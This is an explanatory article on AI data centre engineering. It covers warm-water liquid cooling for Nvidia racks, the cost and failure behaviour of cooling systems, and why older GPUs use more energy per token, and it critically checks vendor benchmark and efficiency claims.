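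Supplying coolant at 45°C reduces the need for chillers because outdoor air is usually colder than that. If the coolant leaves the CDU 3 degrees warmer than the water from the dry cooler, and that water is 6 degrees warmer than the air, the dry cooler can maintain 45°C coolant without a chiller until the outdoor air reaches 36°C. For 30°C coolant, the limit is 21°C. Manish AI gives a supply temperature of 30 to 35°C for GB300 racks.

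The Tampa simulation shows the same effect. A dry cooler could not keep the building water at 32°C in summer, but it held 45°C all year. Because the CDU has a 2-degree approach, the simulated racks received coolant at 47°C. This is slightly above Nvidia's limit, so a real Tampa site would need a little cooler building water.

How much an operator gains therefore depends on the climate. Parker contrasts the Scottish Highlands with Phoenix, where summer afternoons often exceed 40°C, and quotes Nvidia's director of data centre cooling, Ali Heydari, as saying that chillers might be needed for perhaps 1 per cent of the year in some climates. Chillers that run for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours, use very little energy, but a power-limited site still has to reserve enough power to run them on the hottest afternoon. The operator can use that power for more racks only by doing without chillers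 or by capping GPU power during those hours.

The 45°C figure is an upper limit, and there is no reason to approach it at sites with cold outside air. Transistors leak more current when they are hot, so warmer coolant increases the chip's power consumption. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) calls this a paradox of warm-water cooling, since the cooling plant saves electricity while the chips waste more.

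It is uncertain how much more power a hotter chip draws. Frore, which makes cold plates, says electrical leakage roughly doubles with every 10 degrees, and its thermal model predicts about 15 per cent more tokens from a Rubin GPU that runs 10 degrees cooler. Alkharabsheh and colleagues measured a smaller effect on an older processor, whose power draw rose by 6 per cent as it heated from 61°C to 87°C, the temperature at which it slowed down. Parker says that Rubin keeps its full performance with 45°C coolant. That may well be true, but at a higher power draw it would still produce fewer tokens per joule.

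### Nvidia's energy and water claims

Ko and colleagues cite an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.4 for US data centres in 2023. PUE is a building's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment, so at 1.4 everything other than computing, including cooling, electrical losses and lighting, takes 29 per cent of the total. Nvidia's articles on liquid cooling use a figure of up to 40 per cent for cooling alone, but it describes older data centres and is a poor baseline for a modern site.

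Nvidia claims more specifically that a 50-megawatt site could save over $4 million a year in energy and water for cooling. Lockwood estimates that Microsoft pays $100 per megawatt-hour, and at that price the site's electricity would cost about $44 million for a year at full power. The claimed saving is around 9 per cent of that, which is plausible for a site that replaces chillers with dry coolers and modest compared with the other figures in Nvidia's marketing.

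In the Tampa study, replacing air cooling with 45°C liquid has a larger effect, lowering PUE from 1.43 to 1.25 and total energy by 38 per cent. About 53 per cent of the saving comes from removing the fans inside the servers, which PUE counts as computing equipment, and 44 per cent comes from the cooling plant. For the fan figure to be right, the fans in the air-cooled version must use more than a quarter of the servers' electricity, which is a lot even for dense machines. The warm-water system is slightly less efficient than chilled-water liquid cooling for about 9 per cent of the year, when the hall is lightly loaded and the weather is cool, partly because it has an extra chiller for the room air. A rack without fans should avoid much of this inefficiency.

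Parker says that conventional cooling towers use about 2.6 million gallons (10 million litres) of water per megawatt each year, and that dry coolers in a favourable climate reduce this to near zero. The near-zero figure is sound, because a dry cooler evaporates no water. Water use in the simulated Tampa hall also falls to zero, from 3.45 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. That starting point is about three times Parker's figure for conventional towers, so the amount saved depends heavily on what the dry cooler replaces.

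Nvidia's older claim that the GB200 NVL72 is 300 times more water-efficient than air-cooled systems is harder to interpret, because Nvidia doesn't show the calculation. Nvidia also claims the rack is 25 times more energy-efficient, so a good part of the 300-fold gain presumably comes from doing more computing per kilowatt-hour and would exist with any kind of cooling.

All these figures count only water used on site. Power stations also evaporate water, typically a little under a litre per kilowatt-hour for a modern gas plant with a cooling tower and about 2.5 litres for coal or nuclear. Wind and solar use almost none. A megawatt of computing at a site with a PUE of 1.1 uses 9.6 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a gas, coal or nuclear plant may evaporate 7 to 24 million litres a year to supply it. That can exceed the water saved by the dry cooler. Removing chillers reduces electricity use,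 and therefore some of this off-site water use, but "zero water consumption" covers only the building and excludes the water used to generate its electricity.

Iceotope's *Extending 45°C Cooling Beyond NVIDIA’s Rubin AI Factories* raises a different objection, that only sites designed for warm water can get the savings, since older halls would need expensive refits. Iceotope sells a rival form of liquid cooling, so it has an interest in making this argument. But it is right that a dry cooler has to be large enough for the site's heat and climate, and that installing a new rack doesn't add one to a hall with chillers and air handlers.

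### When the coolant stops moving

In an air-cooled hall, a short power cut is usually harmless. Batteries keep the servers on while the cooling stops, and generators restart the cooling within about a minute, before the hall warms enough to matter. Davis and Bizo say most data centres therefore leave the cooling equipment off the battery supply to save money. They estimate that servers cooled by cold plates with ordinary liquid coolant have only seconds before the loss of cooling affects them. Systems whose coolant boils at the chip have 30 to 60 seconds, and tanks that submerge whole servers have minutes.

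Alkharabsheh and colleagues tested a cooling failure by switching off both pumps. At full load with 45°C coolant, their hottest servers, with chips rated at 160 watts, began to slow down after 23 seconds. Coolant at 20°C extended that to 34 seconds. Load had a larger effect than coolant temperature, as the servers lasted 56 seconds at a quarter of full utilisation with the 45°C coolant, and five minutes when idle.

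A modern GPU has much less time before it overheats if cooling stops. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that an 8-GPU liquid-cooled server, including its metal and water, absorbs 12,000 joules for each degree it warms. With no heat removed, eight chips at 2.3 kilowatts each would warm it by 1.5 degrees per second and use up a 20-degree margin in 13 seconds.

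Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the heat spreads evenly through the server. If the heat stays in a cold plate containing half a kilogram of copper and a little water, the plate warms by nearly 8 degrees per second and uses up the margin in under three seconds. Vertiv, which sells backup power for cooling equipment, says a high-power chip can reach its limit in less than one second. That would require nearly all the heat to stay in the chip and its lid, so it looks like a worst case. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) gives the time as "seconds". All of these times are too short for a technician to respond.

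The GPU normally slows down or shuts off before it is damaged. Vertiv warns that memory, power regulators and storage may have less protection. Users lose the service in any case, and if a CDU feeds several racks, its failure can interrupt all of them at once.

Spare pumps protect against mechanical failures. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues stopped one of their two pumps, the flow fell to 68 per cent of normal and the chip warmed by less than a degree. They tested only 14 servers on a system built for 42, but calculated that a full rack would also have stayed below the temperature at which its chips slow down. But a power cut stops both pumps, so they recommend putting them on battery power too.

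Backing up the coolant distribution units (CDUs) with batteries takes little capacity. Vertiv sizes a battery-backed supply of 90 to 120 kilovolt-amperes for the CDUs that cool 4 megawatts, or 2 to 3 per cent of the load. The equipment must still suit the pumps, because their motors draw extra current when they start. A voltage dip of 10 to 15 per cent can also trip the pumps' controls, so a dip that doesn't disrupt the computers could still stop their cooling.

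Keeping the pumps running helps even if the outdoor fans stop, because the water in the pipes can absorb some heat. A 1-megawatt load warms a thousand litres of water by 10°C in about 42 seconds. A site that already supplies coolant at 45°C does not have this margin below its normal limit, which is another reason to run cooler when the weather allows. Operators can also reduce the load quickly by having the software that serves models stop sending requests to the affected racks. Leaks also cause downtime, and spare pumps do not prevent them.

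### What the parts cost and where cold plates reach their limit

The cooling parts inside a rack are cheap compared with the GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that these parts cost $49,860 for a GB300 rack. The 18 compute trays account for $40,680 and the nine switch trays for $9,180. A cold plate for a GPU or CPU costs about $300.

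Morgan Stanley estimates that the cooling parts for a Vera Rubin rack cost $55,710, with cold plates at $400 each. The article gives this as a 17 per cent increase, but the two totals differ by 12 per cent. The estimate dates from November 2025 and assumes 1,800-watt GPUs, so the parts for the 2,300-watt version may cost more. They would still be only a few per cent of the price of a rack that costs millions. The estimate excludes CDUs, building pipes and outdoor equipment.

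The amount of heat a cold plate can handle is less clear. Tom's Hardware expected Rubin Ultra to be rated at 3,600 watts per package, and thought this might require new cold plates, immersion in liquid or channels built into the chip package. That rating was for the design with four pieces of silicon, which Nvidia has reportedly dropped. CoolIT, an Nvidia supplier, already advertises cold plates for more than 4,000 watts, although Nvidia's summary doesn't give the coolant temperature they need.

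Cold plates will probably remain the standard for some time. Immersion in a fluid that boils at the chip once seemed their natural successor, but *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* says that regulation of PFAS, the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals used in many such fluids, has hindered it. Ko and colleagues add that immersion is costly and hard to fit into existing air-cooled halls. With cold plates, hotter chips will need either lower thermal resistance or colder coolant. At the 0.022 degrees per watt calculated for Rubin, a 3,600-watt chip would run 78 degrees above its coolant. Keeping it at 95°C would require coolant at 17°C, and in most climates the operator would have to turn the chillers back on for much of the year.

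## Why older hardware uses more energy per token

Older hardware is inefficient only by comparison with newer hardware, which produces the same tokens with less energy. An H100 bought in 2023 needs no more electricity per token today than it did when it was new. Its transistors slow down very slightly with years of use, but manufacturers set the voltage with a margin for that. The same card often does more work per joule now, because engineers keep improving the software that runs on it.

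Published figures for Vera Rubin's advantage per megawatt over the GB300, the previous generation, range from 2 to 30 times. They may all be correct, because they describe different AI models, speeds and software.

### From tokens per megawatt to joules per token

Energy per token is all-in power divided by tokens per second, so one million divided by the tokens per second per megawatt gives the joules per token.

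*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt for Vera Rubin running DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, at 300 tokens per second per user. That is 10.4 joules per output token, about what a 10-watt LED bulb uses in one second. At 350 tokens per second per user, output falls to 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt, or 14.1 joules per token.

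These figures are per output token. Each request in the test had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the megawatt includes the power for the GPUs that process the prompts. The 10.4 joules per output token therefore includes the energy for processing about eight input tokens. Divided among all nine tokens, the energy is about 1.2 joules per token.

The convention can change the answer by far more than that. InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark suite, includes a test called AgentX that replays recorded sessions of coding agents. On its dashboard, SemiAnalysis lists a GB200 rack at 16 million tokens per second per megawatt, or 0.06 joules per token. That figure makes the GB200 look 170 times more efficient than the rack that replaces it, apparently because the dashboard counts input tokens too, and an agent sends its whole history again at every step. *AgentX* (Quilici,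 Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports one set of runs in which the median request had 88,000 input tokens and the median answer only 413. Most of that input is text the machine has already processed and still holds in memory, so it takes very little energy.

### A model of serving time

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) contains a model simple enough to work through by hand. It assumes that arithmetic and data movement can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

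serving time = the longer of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

Epoch's example is a GB200 NVL72 rack running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack has to repeat this for every output token, so the reads take 0.87 seconds for 1,000 tokens.

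A single reading serves every request the rack is handling at that moment, a group called a batch. Over a whole request, each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of reading that user's own KV cache and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The table shows the total times for different batch sizes. Its last column assumes that the rack draws 135 kilowatts throughout, 72 times the GB200's all-in power of 1.87 kilowatts.

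| Users in the batch | Arithmetic | Data movement | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 ms | 870 ms | 117 J |
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 1.2 J |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,304 ms | 0.2 J |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 0.2 J |

With 100 users, the arithmetic units are busy for only a sixth of the time. Doubling the chip's memory speed would halve the processing time, but doubling its arithmetic speed would not reduce it. With 2,000 users, doubling the arithmetic speed would halve the time and faster memory would not help. The change from a memory limit to an arithmetic limit happens at about 870 users. Beyond that, a larger batch saves no energy and makes everyone wait longer. Long prompts lower this threshold, because the arithmetic for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones) grows quickly with length. At 25,000 input tokens, the rack reaches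 its arithmetic limit with only 130 users.

Real racks don't perform this well. Epoch fitted the model to 111 InferenceX runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, GPUs reached 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The delay includes time spent starting each small program on the GPU and waiting for messages from other chips.

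That delay matters a great deal for small batches. Reading the parameters at 30 per cent of the rated speed takes 2.9 milliseconds, and with the delay each token takes 7.9 milliseconds. Doubling the memory speed would cut that by only 18 per cent, to 6.4 milliseconds. New chips mostly offer more memory bandwidth and faster arithmetic, which do not remove the delay. Ibarra and colleagues think Rubin's memory is unlikely to respond any sooner than Blackwell's, though Rubin needs fewer back-and-forth messages between GPUs.

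### What the newer chips do better

The most familiar cause is that older manufacturing processes make larger transistors, which have more capacitance and so take more energy to switch. The table uses specifications that Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) compiled for a study of second-hand GPUs, and Nvidia's rated chip powers. The two values for the A100 are for versions with different amounts of memory.

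| GPU | TSMC process | Rated power | 16-bit arithmetic per watt | Memory bandwidth per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 300 W | 0.4 trillion operations/s | 3.0 GB/s |
| A100 | 7 nm | 400 W | 0.8 trillion operations/s | 3.9–5.1 GB/s |
| H100 | N4 (4 nm class) | 700 W | 1.4 trillion operations/s | 4.8 GB/s |
| B200 | 4NP (4 nm class) | 1,000 W | 2.3 trillion operations/s | 8.0 GB/s |

Across three generations, arithmetic per watt rose a little over fivefold and memory bandwidth per watt rose less than threefold. Both rose about 1.6-fold from the H100 to the B200, two chips that TSMC makes on closely related processes. Benchmarks show Blackwell racks outperforming Hopper servers by 50 times or more on some models, so most of that gap must come from something other than these two improvements.

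Older hardware uses more energy per token partly because it doesn't support the smallest number formats. A parameter stored in 8 bits takes up half the memory of one stored in 16, takes half as long to read, and lets the same silicon do roughly twice as many operations. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 can compute with numbers as small as 8 bits, and Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 with numbers as small as 4. At 8 bits, DeepSeek R1 needs 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 in an 8-GPU H100 server, so it needs two servers. At 4 bits, it fits in less than a quarter of the memory of eight B200s.

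The older chip can recover part of this advantage with software that stores the parameters at 4 bits on a Hopper GPU and expands them just before each multiplication. This saves memory and reading time, but it adds a step and doesn't speed up the arithmetic. The 4-bit format accounts for less of the gap between generations than Nvidia's presentations might suggest. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that the GB300's largest lead over the H100 was 100-fold when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and 65-fold when both chips used 8-bit numbers.

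Rubin goes further with a mode that stores each parameter as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. Each 64-bit table covers 512 parameters, which adds an eighth of a bit per parameter. This reduces the storage for Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090. The effect on answer quality depends on how well the eight values fit the parameters, and one table per 512 parameters is fairly coarse.

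Memory bandwidth has the largest effect at moderate batch sizes, as in the second row of Epoch's table. Rubin has 2.8 times the bandwidth of the GB300's GPU. But its reported power rating is 2.3 kilowatts, compared with 1.4 for the older chip, so its bandwidth per watt is only about 1.7 times as high.

Memory capacity also matters, because users' KV caches go in the memory left over after the model's weights are loaded. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 850 gigabytes when stored as 4-bit weights with scaling factors. Eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes and eight B300s have 2,304, which leaves about 690 and 1,450 for the caches. The eight B300s have 50% more memory but more than twice as much space for caches. In the test by Quilici and colleagues, the B300 server held the caches for 43 million tokens and the B200 server 22 million.

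With 384 agent sessions running, the B300s still had 91 per cent of the earlier context in their own memory. The B200s had only 73 per cent with 196 sessions, and had to fetch most of the rest from the slower CPU memory. When part of the context isn't in either memory, the GPUs have to process it again, which uses the full amount of energy. The H200 has less memory than the B200 or B300. It can serve DeepSeek V4 to a few users at a cost close to the B200's, but with many users the delays become unreasonable.

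### What 72 linked GPUs add

The size of the NVLink domain explains much of the difference between 8-GPU servers and rack-scale systems. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts per expert layer and sends each token to eight of them. If eight GPUs share the experts, each holds 32 per layer. If 64 GPUs share them, each holds four, which frees memory for KV caches. The 64 GPUs also read one copy of the parameters between them, whereas eight separate servers would read eight. Each expert also receives tokens from a much larger batch, so a GPU processes more tokens each time it reads an expert's parameters.

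The drawback is that every GPU must send tokens to every other GPU twice per layer. Inside an NVL72 rack, this traffic runs over NVLink. Between ordinary servers, it has to use the outside network, and SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* calculates that this would make it 18 times slower.

SemiAnalysis shows a GPU in a GB300 rack producing four times as many tokens as one of the same generation in an 8-GPU B300 server, when both run DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90 tokens per second per user. The two GPUs share the same manufacturing process and number format. The gain depends on the wiring, so an owner of 8-GPU servers can't get it from a software update.

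The advantage of racks over 8-GPU servers nearly disappears at high speeds, though. When each user receives tokens faster, fewer users can share the machine, and the smaller batch fits comfortably on eight GPUs. Patel and colleagues found that a GB200 GPU produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens per second per user, but had nearly no advantage at 130. Smaller models also benefit less from racks. On MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters, Quilici and colleagues got more tokens per dollar from 8-GPU servers than from racks, partly because nobody had yet tuned the software to spread that model across many GPUs.

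### What the benchmarks measured

SemiAnalysis tested nearly 1,000 GPUs for InferenceX v2 in February 2026, with tuning help from the manufacturers. On DeepSeek R1, a GPU in a GB200 rack delivered up to 55 times the performance of an H100 at 75 tokens per second per user, and up to 98 times at 116 tokens per second per user. A Hopper rack of 32 GPUs draws about 40 kilowatts and a GB200 rack of 72 draws about 125, so each newer GPU uses about 1.4 times as much power. An advantage of 55 times per GPU is therefore roughly 40 times per megawatt. IT-Online reports that Nvidia interprets the data as showing up to 50 times the performance per megawatt for the GB300.

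CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, tested Vera Rubin in July 2026 and announced that it produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 at about 150 tokens per second per user on a pre-production Dell rack and compared the result with a GB200 running software from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues compared the same Rubin results with their own July 2026 measurements of a GB300, a slightly newer chip than the GB200. Rubin then produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many near 200. At 150, the ratio must lie between these two, so the newer software and chip remove more than half of the tenfold gain.

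Nvidia measured its largest gain on AgentX, where Vera Rubin produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as a GB300 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user.

| Comparison | Newer system's lead | Model and test | Tokens/s per user | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 against H100, per GPU | 55× | DeepSeek R1, fixed length | 75 | Patel and colleagues |
| GB300 against H200, per MW | up to 40× | DeepSeek R1, fixed length | Not stated | InferenceX, as Nvidia reports it |
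| GB300 against H200, per MW | up to 15× | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | Not stated | AgentX, as Nvidia reports it |
| GB300 against H200, per MW | about 80× | Kimi K3, AgentX | Not stated | AgentX, as Nvidia reports it |
| Vera Rubin against GB200 with 2025 software, per MW | 10× | DeepSeek R1, fixed length | 150 | CoreWeave |
| Vera Rubin against GB300 with July 2026 software, per MW | about 2× | DeepSeek R1, fixed length | Up to 100 | CoreWeave (Rubin), Ibarra and colleagues (GB300) |
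| The same | about 4× | The same | Near 200 | The same |
| The same | 5.4× | The same | 300 | The same |
| Vera Rubin against GB300, per MW | up to 30× | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | 160 | Nvidia |

### How one pair of machines gives such different ratios

Suppose an old machine needs a fixed 5 milliseconds per token, plus 0.01 milliseconds for each user in the batch. A new machine that draws the same power needs 3 milliseconds, plus 0.005 milliseconds per user. These numbers are invented, but the formula follows Epoch's model. The new machine is about 1.7 times as fast in the fixed part and twice as fast in the per-user part.

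An operator who promises each user 100 tokens a second has 10 milliseconds to produce each token. The fixed part takes 5 milliseconds on the old machine, which leaves enough time to serve 500 users. It takes 3 milliseconds on the new machine, and the remaining 7 are enough for 1,400 users.

| Tokens/s per user | Time for each token | Users, old machine | Users, new machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
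| 50 | 20 ms | 1,500 | 3,400 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 ms | 500 | 1,400 | 2.8 |
| 150 | 6.7 ms | 167 | 733 | 4.4 |
| 182 | 5.5 ms | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| 200 | 5 ms | 0 | 400 | None |

Near the old machine's top speed, its output approaches zero, so the ratio can grow without limit. The large ratios in those rows come from the old machine's falling output, not from any improvement in the new machine.

Real curves are less smooth, because operators change how they divide a model among GPUs as the speed rises. Rubin's lead over the GB300 shrinks again after 200 tokens per second, then jumps to 5.4 times at 300, the highest speed the GB300 can reach. The introduction to the SemiAnalysis article gives 5.4 as Rubin's lead over the GB200, but the GB200 can't reach 300 tokens per second.

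The same effect probably accounts for a good part of Nvidia's figure of 30 times. In SemiAnalysis figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 GPU handles 103,380 tokens per second in total when each user gets 96 tokens per second, but only 6,914 when each user gets 159, a fifteenfold drop. At the higher speed, even the older B200 in an 8-GPU server does 15 per cent better than the GB300. Nvidia compared Rubin with the GB300 at 160 tokens per second per user. If the throughput of its GB300 baseline fell by a similar factor, Rubin at 160 does about twice as much work per megawatt as the GB300 at 96. An operator could reasonably describe that as the same efficiency gain as in the fixed-length test, but at a much higher speed.

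An operator's own speed target therefore matters more than the advertised multiple when deciding what to replace. The operator of a free chatbot that runs at 50 tokens a second should expect about twice the output per megawatt from replacing a GB300 with Vera Rubin. That is more than the earlier guess of almost no gain for untuned software, but less than any of the advertised multiples. A premium "fast mode" might get four times the output per megawatt or more, and the old racks can't reach some speeds however much energy they use.

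### Software gains on chips already installed

Patel and colleagues tracked the performance of the same chips over several months. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the output of a B200 running the serving program SGLang doubled at some speeds. The GB200's maximum throughput rose 20 per cent in just over a month. The H200's performance didn't change in four months, because its software was already close to the hardware's limit. Chips seem to gain most in their first year or two, so early benchmarks of a new generation and year-old benchmarks of the previous one both understate the performance those chips can reach.

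Individual techniques can have a much larger effect. In speculative decoding, a small predictor guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all of them in one step. Each reading of the parameters then yields several tokens instead of one. Some models, including DeepSeek R1, have the predictor built in. On a GB300 at 150 tokens per second per user, switching it on cut the cost per million tokens from $2.35 to $0.11. The rack costs the same per hour either way, so its throughput must have risen about 21-fold, and at constant power the energy per token fell by the same factor. This machine, too, was running near its top speed, and the gain is smaller at larger batches. Epoch estimates that overall throughput rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

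Software can also reduce the fixed delay. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a program that compiles an entire model into one continuous job, so the GPU doesn't have to start thousands of small ones. On an 8-GPU B200 server running the model GLM-5, it delivered 340 tokens per second to a user, compared with the previous best of 181 on a GB300 rack. TileRT serves only one request at a time and produces about two thirds as many tokens per GPU as the GB300 did at 154 tokens per second, so it saves no energy at ordinary speeds. But it lets an operator sell a fast service on servers it already owns, without buying a new rack.

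Older chips can also be less efficient because engineers spend their time tuning software for new ones. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, Hopper runs Kimi K3 badly partly because nobody has written the tuned routines it needs. The 80-fold gap in the table above therefore partly reflects this missing work. A few months of programming might narrow the gap, but it still affects an operator who wants to run the model today. Blackwell owners are in a better position because Rubin can run routines written for Blackwell, whereas Blackwell couldn't run Hopper's, so tuning work on the two newest generations overlaps. That will probably last until Feynman, the generation after Rubin, which needs new routines.

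### A 70-billion-parameter model on retired GPUs

The large ratios all come from very large mixture-of-experts models. Cao and colleagues tested a smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on four generations of hardware. The oldest was the DumpsterCluster, a cluster of 128 V100s built entirely from used parts, which they ran for a year.

A V100 of this kind has 16 gigabytes of memory, and the model needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The usual method splits every layer among several GPUs, which must constantly exchange results over links that are slow on a V100. Cao and colleagues instead wrote software that gives each GPU about one layer and passes the result to the next GPU, in as many as 80 stages. The CPUs handle the transfers while the GPUs compute.

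The study reports carbon emissions per million tokens. Subtracting the share from manufacturing and dividing by the assumed 584 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for China's grid gives the energy per token:

| Hardware | Long prompt, short answer | Short prompt, long answer | Recorded chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | 0.15 J | 0.23 J | 0.13 J |
| 8 H100 | 0.20 J | 0.38 J | 0.76 J |
| 8 A100 | 0.37 J | 0.59 J | 0.94 J |
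| 128 V100 | 6.1 J | 3.6 J | 2.6 J |

The V100s use 16 to 40 times as much energy per token as the B200s. The abstract reports a fourfold carbon gap for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, and a gap of over 40 times for the larger one, both from the test with long prompts. With short prompts and long answers, the gap is about 43 times for the smaller model and 16 times for the larger one, so the results don't show that old GPUs are generally fine for small models.

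The V100 figures may understate its energy use. At 1,512 tokens per second, 6.1 joules per token comes to about 9 kilowatts, or 72 watts for each of the 128 GPUs, which are rated at 300 watts. GPUs in a long pipeline spend some time waiting, but 72 watts is very low for a GPU doing useful work. If they drew closer to their rating, the gap with newer hardware would be several times wider.

The H100 does far better with a model of this size, which fits on eight GPUs of either kind, so its small NVLink domain and limited memory aren't a disadvantage. In two of the three tests, it uses only 1.3 to 1.7 times as much energy per token as the B200, even though the B200 ran much newer serving software. In the third, which uses recorded chats, it uses almost six times as much, though its older software may explain part of the difference.

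These results support moving Hopper servers to smaller models, at least where the power is available. Replacing H100s that run a 70-billion-parameter model might free only a quarter to two fifths of their electricity, whereas an operator who compares generations on DeepSeek R1 would conclude that H100s waste nearly all of it. V100s make sense only where electricity is cheap and plentiful.

### What energy per token leaves out

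A token is a poor unit of useful work. A larger model may solve a problem in 500 tokens that a smaller one fails to solve in 5,000, yet the smaller model would score better on joules per token. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) instead measures how many coding agents a megawatt can support at an acceptable speed. Blackwell also clearly outperforms Hopper on this measure. It removes the need to choose which tokens to count, but it still holds the model fixed and does not assess the quality of its work.

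The quality of a model's output can also depend on how it is run. In Patel and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher with 8-bit numbers than with 4-bit ones, but the test used school mathematics problems that were too easy to reveal much. Rubin can skip half of the attention scores to save time, and Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy.

The speed figures usually ignore the wait for the first token. Operators can raise throughput by holding requests until they have a large batch, but this makes users wait longer. Quilici and colleagues say that services for agents typically keep the wait for the first token between 0.2 and 5 seconds for nine requests in ten. They also propose a measure that includes this wait, output tokens divided by the total time from sending the request to receiving the last token.

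The power figure in the formula is also an assumption. SemiAnalysis uses provisioned power, which suits an operator with a fixed grid connection but overstates the electricity a rack consumes. The difference can be large. OpenAI tested Jalapeño, an inference chip it designed, on InferenceX and found 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak performance per watt of Blackwell systems. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Says Its Jalapeno Chip Beats Nvidia GB300*, OpenAI based this on each chip's power rating, which was 700 watts for Jalapeño, although the chip never drew more than 550. Ibarra and colleagues also assume the same PUE for all liquid-cooled racks, which leaves out any cooling energy Rubin saves by running on warmer water.

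AgentX reproduces the pauses that occur in a coding session when the agent runs a program or searches files, but it doesn't do that work. In a real service, CPUs do it, and a faster GPU doesn't reduce the electricity they use.

Making new chips also takes energy, which people sometimes cite as a reason to keep old ones. Cao and colleagues estimate that making a B200's silicon and memory emits about 75 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or 25 a year over three years. Running the GPU at 700 watts for a year on the average US grid causes about 2,400 kilograms of emissions. Manufacturing is then only about 1 per cent of the yearly total, so even a small improvement in efficiency outweighs it. On wind power, running the GPU causes only about 60 kilograms a year, and keeping an old chip becomes a more serious option. The manufacturing estimate leaves out the rest of the server, the cooling equipment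 and the building.

The formula also leaves out price and downtime. A Rubin GPU costs its owner about 1.5 times as much per hour as one in a GB300 rack. A standard AgentX run lasts 30 minutes on working hardware with a steady supply of requests, but a rack in service keeps using power when few requests arrive at night and when parts fail.

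## How often AI accelerators fail and how long they last

Most failures of AI accelerators are temporary. A program crashes, someone restarts it, and it runs again on the same chip. Permanent failures are much rarer, but published failure rates often count both. The most quoted rate, 9 per cent of GPUs a year, comes from counting interrupted training runs.

### From a flipped bit to a dead chip

An error is a wrong value or a lost signal, such as a bit in memory that changes from 0 to 1. Many errors do no harm. GPU memory uses an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores check bits alongside the data so that the GPU can repair a single wrong bit in a block. If two bits in the same block are wrong, the GPU can detect the error but can't repair it.

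An interruption happens when an error stops a program. A repair is anything that puts the hardware back into service, from a reset to a new cable. A GPU is dead when it can't be repaired and must be replaced.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes how A100 and H100 GPUs handle uncorrectable memory errors. The driver ends the program that was using the bad address, blocks that page of memory and marks the faulty row of memory cells. At the next reset, a spare row takes over. The user loses the job, but the GPU remains usable because it can replace up to 512 rows this way. Engineers swap the GPU only if row replacement keeps failing.

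Nvidia's driver reports faults as numbered codes, and each code has a standard remedy. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report from a company that makes software for GPU clusters, includes these:

| Fault | Standard remedy |
|---|---|
| Memory error confined to one program | Restart the program |
| The GPU's control processor stops responding | Reset the GPU |
| NVLink error | Reset the GPU |
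| The server can no longer find the GPU ("fell off the bus") | Reboot the server |

None of these remedies involves a new GPU, although a fault that keeps coming back may eventually lead to one.

Estimates of how often a restart is enough to fix a failure vary widely. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites figures of 22.7 per cent, from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 per cent, from a study of 256 GPUs. Broken machines presumably didn't cause all the other failures at ByteDance, since a restart doesn't fix a bug in the training program either.

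### What a failure rate predicts

The annualised failure rate scales a count of failures to one year:

annualised failure rate = failures ÷ (number of devices × years observed)

Ten failures among 1,000 GPUs in six months is a failure rate of 2 per cent a year. Engineers often use the inverse, the mean time between errors or failures, which is the total running time of all devices divided by the number of events. In this example it is 438,000 hours, or 50 years.

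That doesn't mean a GPU will last 50 years. About one in 1,000 people aged 30 dies each year in a rich country, so by the same arithmetic their "mean time between deaths" is 1,000 years. This figure correctly reflects the death rate at age 30, but it can't be used to predict how long those people will live, because death rates rise with age.

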